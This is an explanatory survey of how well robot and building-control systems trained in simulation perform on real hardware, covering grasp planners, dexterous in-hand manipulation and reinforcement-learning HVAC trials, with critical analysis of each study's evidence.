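While Google's arms were learning from colour images, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had trained a controller on synthetic depth images and found that it transferred well. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, generated 6.7 million examples from 1,500 three-dimensional models. They did not simulate the arm picking anything up. Instead, a formula judged each grasp u:

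S = 1 if E_Q > 0.002 and the gripper hits neither the object nor the table; otherwise S = 0

E_Q measures how large a disturbing force the grasp can resist, averaged over small errors in position and friction. The camera model was equally simple:

y = α ŷ + ε

Here ŷ is the perfect depth image, α is a random factor that varies by about 3%, and ε is noise that varies smoothly across the image. The network learned to estimate the probability that S = 1 for a given image and grasp. On the robot, it scored several hundred possible grasps, and the arm carried out the one with the highest score.

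Mahler's team tested the method on an ABB YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot, with operators who did not know which method had chosen each grasp.

| Test objects | Synthetic data | 400 real grasps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 awkward shapes included in training | 93% | 80% |
| 10 unfamiliar household objects | 80% | 68% |

The real dataset was far too small for a fair comparison with the synthetic data. The network that scored 93% was also trained on synthetic data for all 1,500 models and then for the eight awkward shapes. Training only on synthetic data for those eight shapes gave 83%, within the margin of error of the 80% from real grasps of the same shapes. The advantage of synthetic data came from being able to generate it for many other objects.

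A later version with a better search for grasps succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts on 40 household objects, including a washcloth and a can opener. Its training formula would have rejected the grasp with a finger in the sponge as a collision. The success rate suggests that grasps suited to rigid objects can also lift many soft ones, so this flaw in the simulation mattered less than it might have.

Dex-Net's task was easier than Google's in several ways. Each object lay alone on a table under an overhead camera, weighed less than 250 grams and fitted a five-centimetre gripper. The arm approached from above and did not adjust its movement on the way. Because all these conditions differed, comparing Dex-Net with GraspGAN cannot show how much of Dex-Net's success came from using depth. Systems with depth cameras can also fail. In Levine's tests, a hand-designed one failed 35 times in 100, partly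 because the camera was too far away to pick out small, flat objects. Some of Dex-Net's failures also involved thin parts that the depth camera had missed.

Later grasp planners handle clutter and more varied approach angles. *GraspGen* (2025) describes one trained only in simulation that succeeded in 81.3% of real grasps. AnyGrasp, which was trained on real colour-and-depth scans, succeeded in 63.7% in the same tests. But AnyGrasp reached 85.7% on isolated objects and 83.3% in one cluttered setting, and 42.9% in each of two others. It had been trained only on tabletop scenes, and *GraspGen-X* (2026) attributes its poor results on shelves to that limitation. The comparison therefore shows the value of training on varied scenes, which simulation makes easier, rather than a general advantage of simulated over real data.

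*ClutterDexGrasp* (2025) reports that a multi-fingered hand succeeded in 83.9% of 167 real grasp attempts in clutter, close to its results in simulation. Turning an object within the hand and fitting parts together require more accurate simulation of contact than grasping does.

### Whether simulation failed or only cost more

In 2015, spending more on computing would not have made simulation work much better for controllers trained on colour images from an unmodified simulator. One such controller scored 99% in simulation but 21% on the robot, so it had little left to learn from more simulated practice.

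The earlier teams lacked a method for dealing with the images. Bousmalis and colleagues describe their work as the first successful transfer from simulation for grasping varied, unfamiliar objects with a single colour camera, and it appeared two years after Pinto and Gupta's experiment. To use simulation, the earlier teams would have had to solve an open research problem with no guarantee of success, whereas collecting real grasps required only robots and time.

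By the end of 2018, simulation-based training required less robot time than training on real data alone. James and colleagues estimated that collecting 5,000 grasps took one day, compared with months for 580,000. None of the teams calculated the total cost, including engineers' time and computing for a thousand or more virtual arms. RCAN also used an existing learning algorithm whose most important safeguard had proved effective on real data.

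After the same 28,000 grasps of further practice, the controller that began with real data still had a small lead. It failed 4% of the time, compared with 6% for RCAN and 8% for heavy randomization. That difference might matter in a warehouse, although sampling error could account for the gap between real data and RCAN.

### Training data in 2026

Most current models with published comparisons learn by imitating demonstrations that a person gives by steering the robot. In simulation, a motion-planning program can generate the demonstrations instead. Developers now use real data, simulated data or both, and no single approach works best in every case.

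*MolmoB0T* (2026) makes the strongest case for training in simulation alone. Its model, MolmoBot, was trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with varied rooms, objects, lighting and camera positions. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, an open-weights model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded 39.2% of the time in the same trials. The trials took place in four settings at two institutions, with objects and rooms MolmoBot had not seen before.

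MolmoBot's 40-point lead over π0.5 does not measure the value of simulated data, because the two models also have different networks. A copy of the older π0 network trained on the simulated data reached only 46.5%, so most of the lead disappears with the change of network. The copy clearly outperformed the original π0, which had the same design but was trained on real data, and this comparison is better evidence that the simulated data helped. Pick-and-place was also one of the tasks that the simulated data covered in depth. On a harder task, pulling doors open, a specialised version grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

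MolmoBot also had the advantage of a vision network that had already learned from a large collection of images and text, while the controllers in the GraspGAN experiment learned to see from scratch, mostly from crude renderings. The team froze MolmoBot's vision network during training so that it would not adapt to the simulator's flaws. "Simulation only" here means only that no real robot data went into training. In 2015, Pinto and Gupta found that prior training on photographs raised their network's accuracy at predicting grasps from 65% to 77%.

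Other models combine simulated training data with general visual knowledge. According to *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), GraspVLA was trained on a billion simulated images plus labelled internet images, and could grasp new categories of object. In *GraspMolmo*, Deshpande and Deng (2025) used 379,000 synthetic examples to adapt a vision-and-language model to choose grasps that suit a written instruction. It chose correctly in 70% of complex real-world cases, compared with 35% for the next best method.

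Many teams mix simulated and real demonstrations, a method called co-training. *HyperSim* (2026) writes its training objective as

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the errors in imitating simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the probability of drawing a simulated example. Simulated demonstrations usually far outnumber real ones, so α is often only a little below 1.

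*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), *V-CAGE* (2026) and *ComSim* (2026) measured the effect of adding simulated demonstrations to a small set of real ones. The table gives success on real robots. The figures for *ComSim* combine results from six test conditions, each with 30 trials. Its network was trained on the simulated data first, then on the real data.

| | Real demonstrations only | With simulated demonstrations added |
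|---|---|---|
| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | 52% with 100 | 86% with 1,500 added |
| *V-CAGE* | 20% with 10 | 55% with 250 added |
| *ComSim* | 26% with 10 | 32% with 200 added |

In *ComSim*'s tests, 10 more real demonstrations raised success to 59%, a much larger gain than the 200 simulated ones gave. The papers may disagree partly because some simulators matched their robots more closely than others. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, matching the simulated scene to the real one added 18 percentage points on average, and matching the demonstrated behaviour added 10. *ComSim* used a standard simulator for this comparison and attributes the small gain from simulated demonstrations to differences in both images and physics. Each team also had a stake in its result, since *V-CAGE* and *Getting Out and Getting Back* present ways of producing simulated data, while *ComSim* presents an alternative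 to the standard simulator.

Adding real demonstrations to a simulated dataset does not always improve results. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk, pick things up and carry them. With 100 real demonstrations and 800 simulated ones, it completed one task in 11 of 20 trials, fewer than with the 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that remaining differences between real and simulated images made the mixture harder to learn from. In *InstructMove* (2026), by contrast, adding 200 real demonstrations to 2,000 simulated ones gave the best result, though the robot lifted the object in only 18 of 50 trials.

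Some of these differences are too small to interpret. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reported 55% success for a method that combined simulation, human demonstrations and robot data, and 45% for one without simulation. Each method had 20 trials, so the difference is two successes. Poor results can also have causes other than the data. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a network called ACT never succeeded at two of the four tasks, whether it trained on real data, simulated data or a mixture. On the same two tasks, adding more simulated data to an equal mixture of real and simulated data improved the success rate of another network, Diffusion Policy, from 60% to 80% and from 30% to 50%.

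Simulated scores may have become more useful for choosing a controller since the RCAN experiment, when they were almost identical for good and bad controllers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which adds reinforcement learning in simulation to co-training, real success generally rose with simulated success as training progressed, though the relationship was imperfect. The method used real demonstrations to keep the controller from drifting towards behaviour that worked only in the simulator.

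## Simulated and real success rates in dexterous and contact-rich manipulation

Turning an object within the hand or fitting a bulb into its socket takes a long series of contacts, whereas a grasping controller has little left to do once the gripper has closed. Each contact depends on friction and small deformations that simulators only approximate. Several teams have measured the resulting performance gap directly by testing the same controller on such tasks in simulation and on hardware.

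### How simulated contact differs from real contact

A simulator first has to calculate where two surfaces touch. Detailed shapes slow this down, so engineers usually simplify them, which removes small features. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a robot hand that sometimes got stuck because the edge of an object had caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked. Simulated edges can also be too sharp. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), also from OpenAI, describes a simulated cube built from 26 small blocks. Its faces locked too easily when slightly misaligned, until the team bevelled the edges by about 1.4 millimetres.

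The next step is to calculate the contact force. Many simulators let the surfaces overlap slightly and push them apart with a stiff spring, f = k d, where d is the overlap. Simple methods of advancing the simulation in steps of length h become unstable unless

k < 4m / h²

where m is the object's mass. For a 78-gram block and steps of 8 milliseconds, values typical of OpenAI's experiments, k must stay below about 4,900 newtons per metre. A finger pressing with 1 newton then sinks at least 0.2 millimetres into the block. OpenAI's simulator, MuJoCo, uses a more stable method, but it also allows a small overlap.

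Friction determines whether the contact sticks or slips. In the usual model it sticks as long as

f_t ≤ μ f_n

where f_t is the force along the surface, f_n the force pressing the surfaces together and μ the friction coefficient. Two fingers pinching the block from opposite sides must each press with at least mg/(2μ) to hold its weight. That is 0.38 newtons if μ is 1, and 0.55 if μ is 0.7. A controller that learned to press with 0.45 newtons in a simulator with μ = 1 would drop the block if the real value were 0.7. Aljalbout and colleagues add that real friction varies with sliding speed. It often falls once sliding begins, so a small slip can become a drop.

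Some simulators apply the friction limit separately along two perpendicular directions. A diagonal force can then reach √2 μ f_n, 41% more than the real limit.

Soft fingertips are another difference between simulation and hardware. A rubber fingertip flattens against an object, and the contact patch resists twisting. A rigid fingertip that touches at a single point does not, so a simulated block held between two such fingers can pivot freely about the line joining them.

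Reinforcement learning can exploit any of these errors. If a light pinch holds because simulated friction is too high, it earns a reward, and training makes it more likely. *Closing the Reality Gap* warns that controllers often learn precarious two-finger pinches this way, and that these pinches fail on hardware. Randomizing friction during training discourages them. If training multiplies μ by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, as Andrychowicz's team did, a controller that presses with 0.45 newtons drops the block in a quarter of its episodes, so training favors pressing harder.

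### Turning a block within the hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to control the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered hand with 24 joints moved by tendons. The hand must turn a block resting on its palm to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation, after which a new target appears. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets, and the score is the number of targets reached.

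A motion-capture system gave the network the positions of the fingertips and the block. The team left out the hand's touch sensors because they would have been hard to simulate. The network had a memory, which helped it adapt to each block. In simulation, the network's internal state after five seconds was enough to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

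To test the randomization, the team trained five networks with different parts of it removed and ran each one ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the networks in case the hand changed during the tests.

| Removed from training | Examples | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.8 | 13 |
| Sensor noise | Jitter and constant offsets in measured positions | 15.1 | 8.5 |
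| Varied physics | Friction varied by 30%, masses by 50%, block size by 5% | 3.5 | 2 |
| Added effects | Play in the tendons, delays of 80 milliseconds, random pushes | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | – | 1.1 | 0 |

Varied physics and added effects both mattered greatly, but each group contains several changes, so the test cannot show whether delay mattered more than play in the tendons, or friction more than mass. Removing sensor noise from training had no clear effect, probably because motion capture is very precise. When the team used cameras to locate the block instead, the same change cut the average from 15.2 to 5.9.

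With full randomization, the network needed about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with three years without randomization. It still performed much worse on the real hand, with an average score of 18.8 compared with 43.4 in simulation. If every rotation were equally likely to fail, these averages would imply a failure rate of about 0.6% per rotation in simulation and 4.6% on hardware, eight times as high.

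The real hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, so the team trained a network further with that joint locked. Its average in simulation barely changed, at 44.2, but its average on the real hand rose to 26.4. The wrist problem was therefore hard to see in the simulated scores. However, the extra training and a different test date may have contributed to the improvement, and ten trials are too few to rule out chance.

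Shapes other than the block were harder. With an octagonal prism, the average fell from 29.0 consecutive rotations in simulation to 7.8 on hardware. The team had designed the randomization for the block and suggested that further tuning would help. With a ball, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because training did not vary how objects roll.

### What the network did with the Rubik's Cube

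In OpenAI's Rubik's Cube experiment, a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, calculated the sequence of moves, and a neural network only controlled the robot hand that carried them out. The network learned to turn the top face by 90 degrees and to flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. A second network located the cube from camera images. In most tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured how far each face had turned.

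Akkaya and colleagues used automatic domain randomization, which adjusts the simulator's parameter ranges during training. It begins with a single simulator set to values measured on the robot. The program repeatedly picks one parameter, such as friction, sets it to one end of its current range and tests the network. After 240 tests, it widens the range slightly if the network averaged at least 20 successes, or narrows it if the average was 10 or less.

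In the real tests, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble, which is as difficult for the hand as solving it. The full scramble took 43 steps (26 face turns and 17 flips), and half of it took 22 steps, including 15 face turns. Each row of the table covers ten trials.

| Training | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
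| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, several months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same network as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best network completed the full scramble in two of ten trials, and in none when it used only cameras to track the state of the cube. Almost all cubes need fewer than 26 quarter-turns, so the success rate on a typical cube should be higher. The low rate also reflects the length of the task, since a hand that succeeds at each step 96% of the time would complete all 43 steps only about one time in six.

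The team compared simulated and real scores on the easier block task, with 500 simulated trials and ten real ones for each network.

| Training | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, long-running and at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two networks with 14 days of training are the fairest comparison, because they differ only in the randomization. The one with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly higher in simulation but only a fifth as high on the real hand. The simulated test used the same ranges, which gave that network an advantage. The best network had far more training, and the team changed the network's design and the simulator during training, so wider ranges may not explain all of its lead.

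Akkaya and colleagues also reran the 2018 network on the real hand, and its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Since 2018 the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, altered the tendon fittings to reduce breakages and changed the motors' torque limits. A controller's score on real hardware can therefore go out of date when the hardware changes.

A more accurate simulator also helped. On a simplified cube with two internal movements instead of six, a network trained in the 2018 simulator averaged 4.8 face turns over ten real trials. A network trained after the team remodelled the finger tendons and recalibrated the joints averaged 14.3.

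### Adding touch and force

*Closing the Reality Gap* adds touch sensing to a different five-fingered hand, the 12-motor XHand. The study lists four gaps between simulation and hardware: perception, actuators, contact, and distribution shift from unfamiliar objects.

Each fingertip has 120 touch sensors. Simulating how the rubber deforms around each one would be too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers calculate only how far each sensor has sunk into the object. For fingertip i, the simulated force and centre of pressure are

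F_i = k Σ_j d_ij

c_i = Σ_j d_ij p_ij / Σ_j d_ij

where d_ij is the depth of sensor j, p_ij its position and k the stiffness of the rubber. Because k cancels out of the second formula, a wrong stiffness does not directly shift the estimated point of contact.

The hand has no torque sensors, so the researchers used motor current instead. They found that fingertip force rises in proportion to current on the real hand and to torque in simulation. They scaled both signals to between 0 and 1 so that the network could use current in place of the torque it had learned to use. They trained the grasping controller by dropping objects into the upturned palm, to discourage fragile pinches.

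The real hand then turned a cube about one axis in 90-degree steps. The researchers ran seven networks with different inputs, ten times each. A sensor inside the cube measured its orientation.

| Network's inputs | Average turns in a row |
|---|---|
| Contact force, force-weighted contact position and cube orientation | 25.1 |
| Without contact force | 13.2 |
| Contact position not weighted by force | 12.2 |
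| Without contact force or force weighting | 7.5 |
| Without any contact information | 1.1 |
| Without cube orientation | 11.2 |
| Cube orientation as a quaternion | 2.9 |

Touch clearly helped on this task, but the experiment varied only the network's inputs, so it does not show how much each of the four gaps matters.

There are also no matching simulated scores, so a lower real score may not mean worse transfer. A quaternion describes an orientation with four numbers and contains the same information as the six-number format that worked best. But two quaternions can describe the same orientation, and the researchers explain that this disrupts learning. The quaternion network may therefore have performed badly in simulation too.

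### Paired scores on other tasks

Foong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDFUL*, trained a four-fingered hand to hold a block while its free fingers did a second job, such as pressing a button. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose robot models on a small arm, using matching simulated and real tasks. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a surgeon's retractor, the tool that holds a wound open. The table lists their results beside OpenAI's, which are average rotations out of a maximum of 50.

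| Task | Simulated | Real | Real trials | Cause suggested by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a block, motion capture (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | 43.4 | 18.8 | 10 | Approximate simulator, including rigid contacts and missing tendons |
| Turn a block, cameras (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | 30.0 | 15.2 | 10 | The same, plus less accurate position estimates |
| Turn a prism (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | 29.0 | 7.8 | 10 | Randomization designed for the block |
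| Turn a block, best network (Akkaya and colleagues) | 46.7 | 32.0 | 10 | – |
| Grasp a retractor (*SimRetract*) | 94% | 90% | 50 | – |
| Put one object in a bin, GR00T N1.7 model (*SO-101 Bench*) | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 | Real bin lighter and easier to knock away |
| Hold a block and push an object (Foong and colleagues) | 70% | 67% | 15 | Hand dropped the block during the second job |
| Hold a block and press a button (Foong and colleagues) | 78% | 53% | 15 | Same |
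| Hold a block and twist a knob (Foong and colleagues) | 62% | 40% | 15 | Same |
| Hold a block and pull a drawer (Foong and colleagues) | 79% | 40% | 15 | Same |
| Hold a block and pick up another object (Foong and colleagues) | 77% | 27% | 15 | Same |

In the *HANDFUL* rows, the controller differed between simulation and hardware. In simulation, the network responded to feedback, and the test began with the block already in a good grasp. On hardware, the robot located the block, chose the closest match from 50 recordings of successful simulated runs and replayed it without further feedback. Every recording had succeeded in simulation, so the drop for the replayed motions should be measured from 100%. In 27 of the 41 failed trials, the hand finished the second task but lost the block.

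In *SO-101 Bench*, every model had a higher success rate in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The benchmark pairs simulated and real episodes. In 57 pairs the model succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the real arm. Some of the simulated objects were smaller than the real ones.

The benchmark's developers conclude that simulated scores are too high but still rank the models correctly. OpenAI's two networks with 14 days of training are a counterexample, since the one with the higher simulated score did far worse on hardware.

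Researchers in two other studies attribute lower success on hardware at least partly to poorly simulated contact. *ExoStart* (2025) trained a robot hand on several tasks, including installing a light bulb. The bulb task had a lower success rate on the real robot, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate simulation of the insertion. *Scalable Dexterous Robot Learning with AR-based Remote Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) tested grasping in 50 real trials. Success fell for a soft ball and a drill but held up well for a bottle. The researchers attribute the drops to imperfect perception and to a simulator that used coarse shapes and did not model how soft surfaces deform. The bottle's simple shape fits that explanation, but the bottle is also easier to grasp, which could also explain its result.

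### Tracing a drop to its cause

A lower score on hardware does not show what went wrong. *SO-101 Bench* gives a plausible explanation for the bin task, but a badly placed grasp could also make the arm knock the bin. Adding weight to the real bin and repeating the trials would test the explanation. If success rose to the simulated level, the bin's weight would be the main cause.

*SimRetract* comes closer to such a test. The researchers removed one part of their system at a time and measured grasping success both in simulation and on the real robot.

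| Part removed | Loss in simulation (percentage points) | Loss on the robot (percentage points) | Extra loss on the robot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that marks the instrument in the image | 6 | 68 | 62 |
| Smoothing of the motion | 8 | 36 | 28 |
| Standoff before the grasp | 10 | 22 | 12 |

The last column separates worse transfer from worse overall performance. Without the mask, the system grasped the retractor in 88% of simulated attempts but only 22% of real ones. The simulated results alone would have suggested that the mask was the least important of the three parts. The comparison does not show which visual difference the mask protects against. It might be the background, the lighting or the surgeon's hand, and finding out would require varying each one separately.

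## Side-by-side trials in instrumented test buildings

A controller for a building's heating and cooling typically sends commands every 15 minutes, far less often than one for a robot hand, so a delay of 20 milliseconds makes no difference. A bad command is more likely to overheat a room or raise the electricity bill than to break anything. But poor results can be just as hard to trace to a cause, because the weather and the people in the building change from day to day.

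In a typical air-conditioned office, a chiller cools water, which flows through a coil of pipes. A fan blows air across the coil and into the room. Movable flaps called dampers set how much outdoor air mixes with the air returning from the room. Simple local control loops hold each part near a target, called a setpoint, such as 22 °C for the room or 7 °C for the chilled water. A learned controller usually chooses the setpoints, and the local loops operate the valves and motors.

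Warmer chilled water makes the chiller more efficient but removes less heat from the air. Outdoor air can cool a room almost for free on a mild day, but it adds to the chiller's work on a hot one. Many electricity suppliers also set time-of-use prices, which are higher at certain hours, so a controller can charge a battery or cool the building before the price rises. *Predictive Optimal Control of Active and Passive Building Thermal Storage Inventory* (Henze and Krarti, 2005) describes this early cooling, or precooling, as using the building's structure as a thermal battery. In Henze and Krarti's trial in Iowa, precooling saved little because the building was too light to store much cold.

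### What a test building makes comparable

In a test building, the experimenters control the lights, run computers on a schedule and replace people with mannequins that give off heat. FLEXLAB, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, also has pairs of identical rooms, or cells, so two controllers can run at the same time, in the same weather and with the same loads. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers and recommends comparing new controllers with a measured baseline, which a twin cell provides directly.

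Separate cells also reduce an error that arises when researchers control only a few rooms of a larger building. If a controller saves energy in winter by letting one room get colder, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters have to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, derive the size of the error. If the price of heat is the same in every room and changes slowly, the overestimate as a fraction of the true saving is

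e = α₁₂ / α₁₀

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and α₁₀ how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors. In their simulated example, α₁₂ was twice α₁₀. The controlled room appeared to save $1.83 over five days, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was only $0.62. Khabbazi and Kircher also cite a review of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them the researchers controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings.

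### Three price tests at FLEXLAB

*Controlling distributed energy resources via deep reinforcement learning for load flexibility* (Touzani, Prakash and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned controller with a rule-based one for just over three weeks in the summer of 2020. Each controller ran a 57-square-metre office cell with solar panels and a 7.2 kWh battery. The team trained the learned controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using four years of local weather. Every 15 minutes, it chose the temperature and flow of the air entering the room and the battery's charging rate. The rule-based controller followed an industry guideline for the air system and fixed schedules for the room's setpoints and the battery.

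The training reward at each step was

r = −E − 3C − λ

where E is the cost of electricity (or the amount used, in the efficiency test), λ a large penalty for battery commands beyond the battery's limits, and C the comfort penalty:

C = 1 − exp(−½(T − T_m)²) + 0.2d

Here T is the room temperature, T_m is the preferred temperature, and d is the number of degrees outside the comfort range, which was 21 to 24 °C during the day. The penalty starts as soon as T differs from T_m and reaches 0.68 when the difference is 1.5 °C.

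The team ran one test at a constant price, one with a very high price from 4 to 9 p.m., and one with three prices close together. The table gives discomfort in degree-hours per day, where an hour at 25 °C counts as one.

| | Efficiency test | Load-shedding test | Load-shifting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kWh | $0.13 | $0.13, rising to $1.33 | $0.11, $0.13 and $0.16 |
| Reported cost saving | 0.6% | 29.4% | 39.6% |
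| Demand at the highest price, rules | – | 242 W | 170 W |
| Demand at the highest price, learned | – | 121 W | 334 W |
| Discomfort, rules | 0.33 | 4.92 | 2.48 |
| Discomfort, learned | 0.99 | 3.68 | 1.27 |

The rule-based controller did better in the efficiency test. The two cells used almost the same amount of energy, and the 0.6% saving could come from a slight difference between the cells, because each controller stayed in the same cell throughout. But the learned controller let the room leave the comfort range for 13% of working hours, compared with 4% for the rule-based controller. The learned controller also heated its cell unnecessarily in the early morning.

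In the load-shedding test, the learned controller cut costs even though it bought about 5% more energy, because it bought less at the high price. On one foggy day, when the solar panels produced little, it charged the battery more than usual before the price rose, which the rule-based controller did not do.

Touzani and colleagues attribute most of the saving to the battery, which the rules clearly underused. The rules discharged it only from 4 to 7 p.m., although the high price lasted until 9 p.m., and left it about half full. The unused charge above their 10% minimum was about 2.9 kWh, more than twice the 1.2 kWh that the cell drew from the grid each day at the high price. That electricity cost about $1.60 a day. A rule that kept discharging until 9 p.m. might have avoided much of that cost. By comparison, the learned controller saved an average of $0.67 a day.

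The learned controller also caused unplanned heating while the price was high. It chose air temperatures and flows that should have left the heating and cooling idle, but in the real cell these commands turned on the heating, which made the room less comfortable and reduced the saving. The team counted a unit of heat from the boiler as about three times as much electricity as a unit of cooling, because it assumed efficiencies of 0.95 for the boiler and 3.0 for the chiller.

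To find the cause, the team ran the same network in the simulator with the weather and loads from the real test. The network chose similar commands, but the simulated cell needed almost no heating. This is good evidence that the simulator's heating model was wrong, although the team could only suggest that the model had oversimplified the building's control sequences. The team had tuned the simulated cell until its indoor temperature matched measurements to within 3%, but the calibration had not covered the test conditions.

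### Cheaper electricity bills, higher peak demand

The load-shifting test went wrong for a different reason. When electricity was most expensive, the learned controller drew nearly twice as much power as the rule-based controller, yet its total cost was lower. Multiplying average demand by hours and price gives an extra cost of about 13 cents a day at the highest price and a saving of about 76 cents a day from lower demand in the cheapest hours.

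The prices gave the controller little incentive to shift its load. Moving one kilowatt-hour from the highest to the lowest price saved 5 cents, compared with $1.20 in the load-shedding test. Cooling through the late afternoon also kept the comfort penalty down. The controller optimized its reward, which had no separate term for reducing peak demand, so even a perfect simulator would not have prevented this result.

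To test how the reward affected the results, Touzani and colleagues repeated the load-shedding prices with a heavier comfort penalty. Discomfort fell from 3.68 to 1.88 degree-hours a day, while the daily cost rose from $2.46 to $2.65. The heavier penalty appears to have been tested on only one day, so the weather may explain part of the change.

In the load-shifting test, the rules instead lowered the cooling setpoint to 20 °C from noon, below the comfort range, and raised it to 26 °C from 4 p.m. This kept demand low at the highest price, but the price difference of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour was too small to pay for much precooling. The rule-based cell also had a preheating mode that overrode its setpoints on cool mornings, while the learned controller used no heating in this test. Some of the 39.6% saving therefore reflects rules and equipment settings that were poorly suited to the prices.

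Other figures in the paper do not fully match the headline savings. In the load-shedding test, the average daily cost fell from $3.13 to $2.46, a saving of 21% rather than the headline 29.4%, and the average demands also imply 21%. In the load-shifting test, the daily costs of $1.62 and $1.03 imply a saving of 36%, while the average demands imply 39.6%. The learned controller clearly cost less in both tests, but the size of its advantage in the load-shedding test is uncertain.

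### Random seeds

For each test, Touzani's team trained eight networks with the same settings but different seeds, the starting values for the random numbers used in training. In both the load-shedding and load-shifting tests, only four of the eight converged on a realistic solution.

The networks trained for the efficiency test varied most. In a simulation of the test period, the worst network led to about 400 kWh more energy use than the best, several times the energy bought for either real cell in a week of the other tests. The team suggests that the constant price made it easier for training to settle on a poor solution.

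For each real test, the team used the network that scored highest over a simulated year. This choice risks the simulation optimisation bias that Muratore and colleagues describe, and the real cell's energy use differed significantly from the simulator's prediction. Only one network ran in the building per test, so the trial doesn't show how much real savings vary between seeds.

Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, had already compared the commands of networks trained with different seeds at FLEXLAB. They ran the networks in shadow mode, where each network received live measurements and calculated commands while another controller operated the building. The paper also examines a battery that did not follow its commands and errors in the simulated fan. The table gives the average difference between the two sets of commands in each comparison.

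| What differed | Air temperature (°C) | Airflow (kg/s) | Battery power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.28 | 0.060 | 163 |
| Fan model used in training | 3.87 | 0.082 | 189 |
| Real or ideal battery | 0.72 | 0.005 | 170 |

The fan typically used about 8.5% of the building's electricity, so the team expected errors in the fan's simulated power use to matter little. Instead, the network trained with the uncalibrated fan model gave very different commands and kept the airflow at its minimum all day. But changing only the random seed had an effect of similar size. With one network for each fan model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the fan data from variation between training runs. Training several networks on each version would show whether the difference persists.

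Shadow mode also cannot show which commands are better, because the building never responds to them. Two networks might provide the same cooling with different combinations of air temperature and airflow.

### A battery that missed its setpoints

Prakash and colleagues ran the same learned controller with the real battery and with an ideal simulated battery of the same specification. In the simulator, the battery charged and discharged at exactly the rate the controller set, but the real one often did not. Over 24 hours, energy cost more than twice as much with the real battery.

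Electricity cost $1.20 per kilowatt-hour more from 4 to 9 p.m. than at other times, so any energy the battery failed to supply in those hours was expensive to replace. The temperature of the air entering the room also lagged behind its setpoint and did not always reach it, because heating and cooling equipment, like a motor, has limited capacity.

In this single-day test, one imperfect actuator caused a large performance gap. The team did not run a rule-based controller with the same battery, and poor tracking would have raised its costs too, so the result doesn't show that rules would have outperformed the learned controller. Touzani and colleagues later found the battery's behaviour too hard to model accurately, so they ran their trial with this flaw left in the simulator. The learned controller still saved money in the load-shedding test.

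### Free cooling on mild days and warm water on hot ones

Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tested a simpler learned controller at FLEXLAB between August and October 2023. They ran it for nine days and the rule-based controller for 22 other days, instead of running both at once in twin cells. Mannequins and equipment still provided the same heat on a fixed schedule, but the weather differed between the two sets of days.

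From 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., the learned controller could open the outdoor damper to 20% or 100% and set the chilled water to 6.7 or 10 °C. The rule-based controller kept the damper at 20% and the water at 6.7 °C throughout. Both controllers aimed for a room temperature of 22 °C, so neither could save energy by choosing a warmer target.

On mild days (average outdoor temperature below 24 °C), the learned controller opened the damper fully for most of the day and used warmer chilled water. To allow for the weather, the team fitted a straight line to each controller's daily energy use against outdoor temperature. By this comparison, the learned controller used 16.8% less energy, based on seven mild days with it and 21 with the rule-based controller. The extra outdoor air also reduced carbon dioxide in the room.

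The straight line corrects for temperature but not for differences in sunshine or humidity, and seven days is a small sample. The rules never used free cooling, and a rule that opened the damper whenever the outdoor air was cool enough might have achieved much of the same saving. The trial is therefore better evidence for using outdoor air than for learning when to use it.

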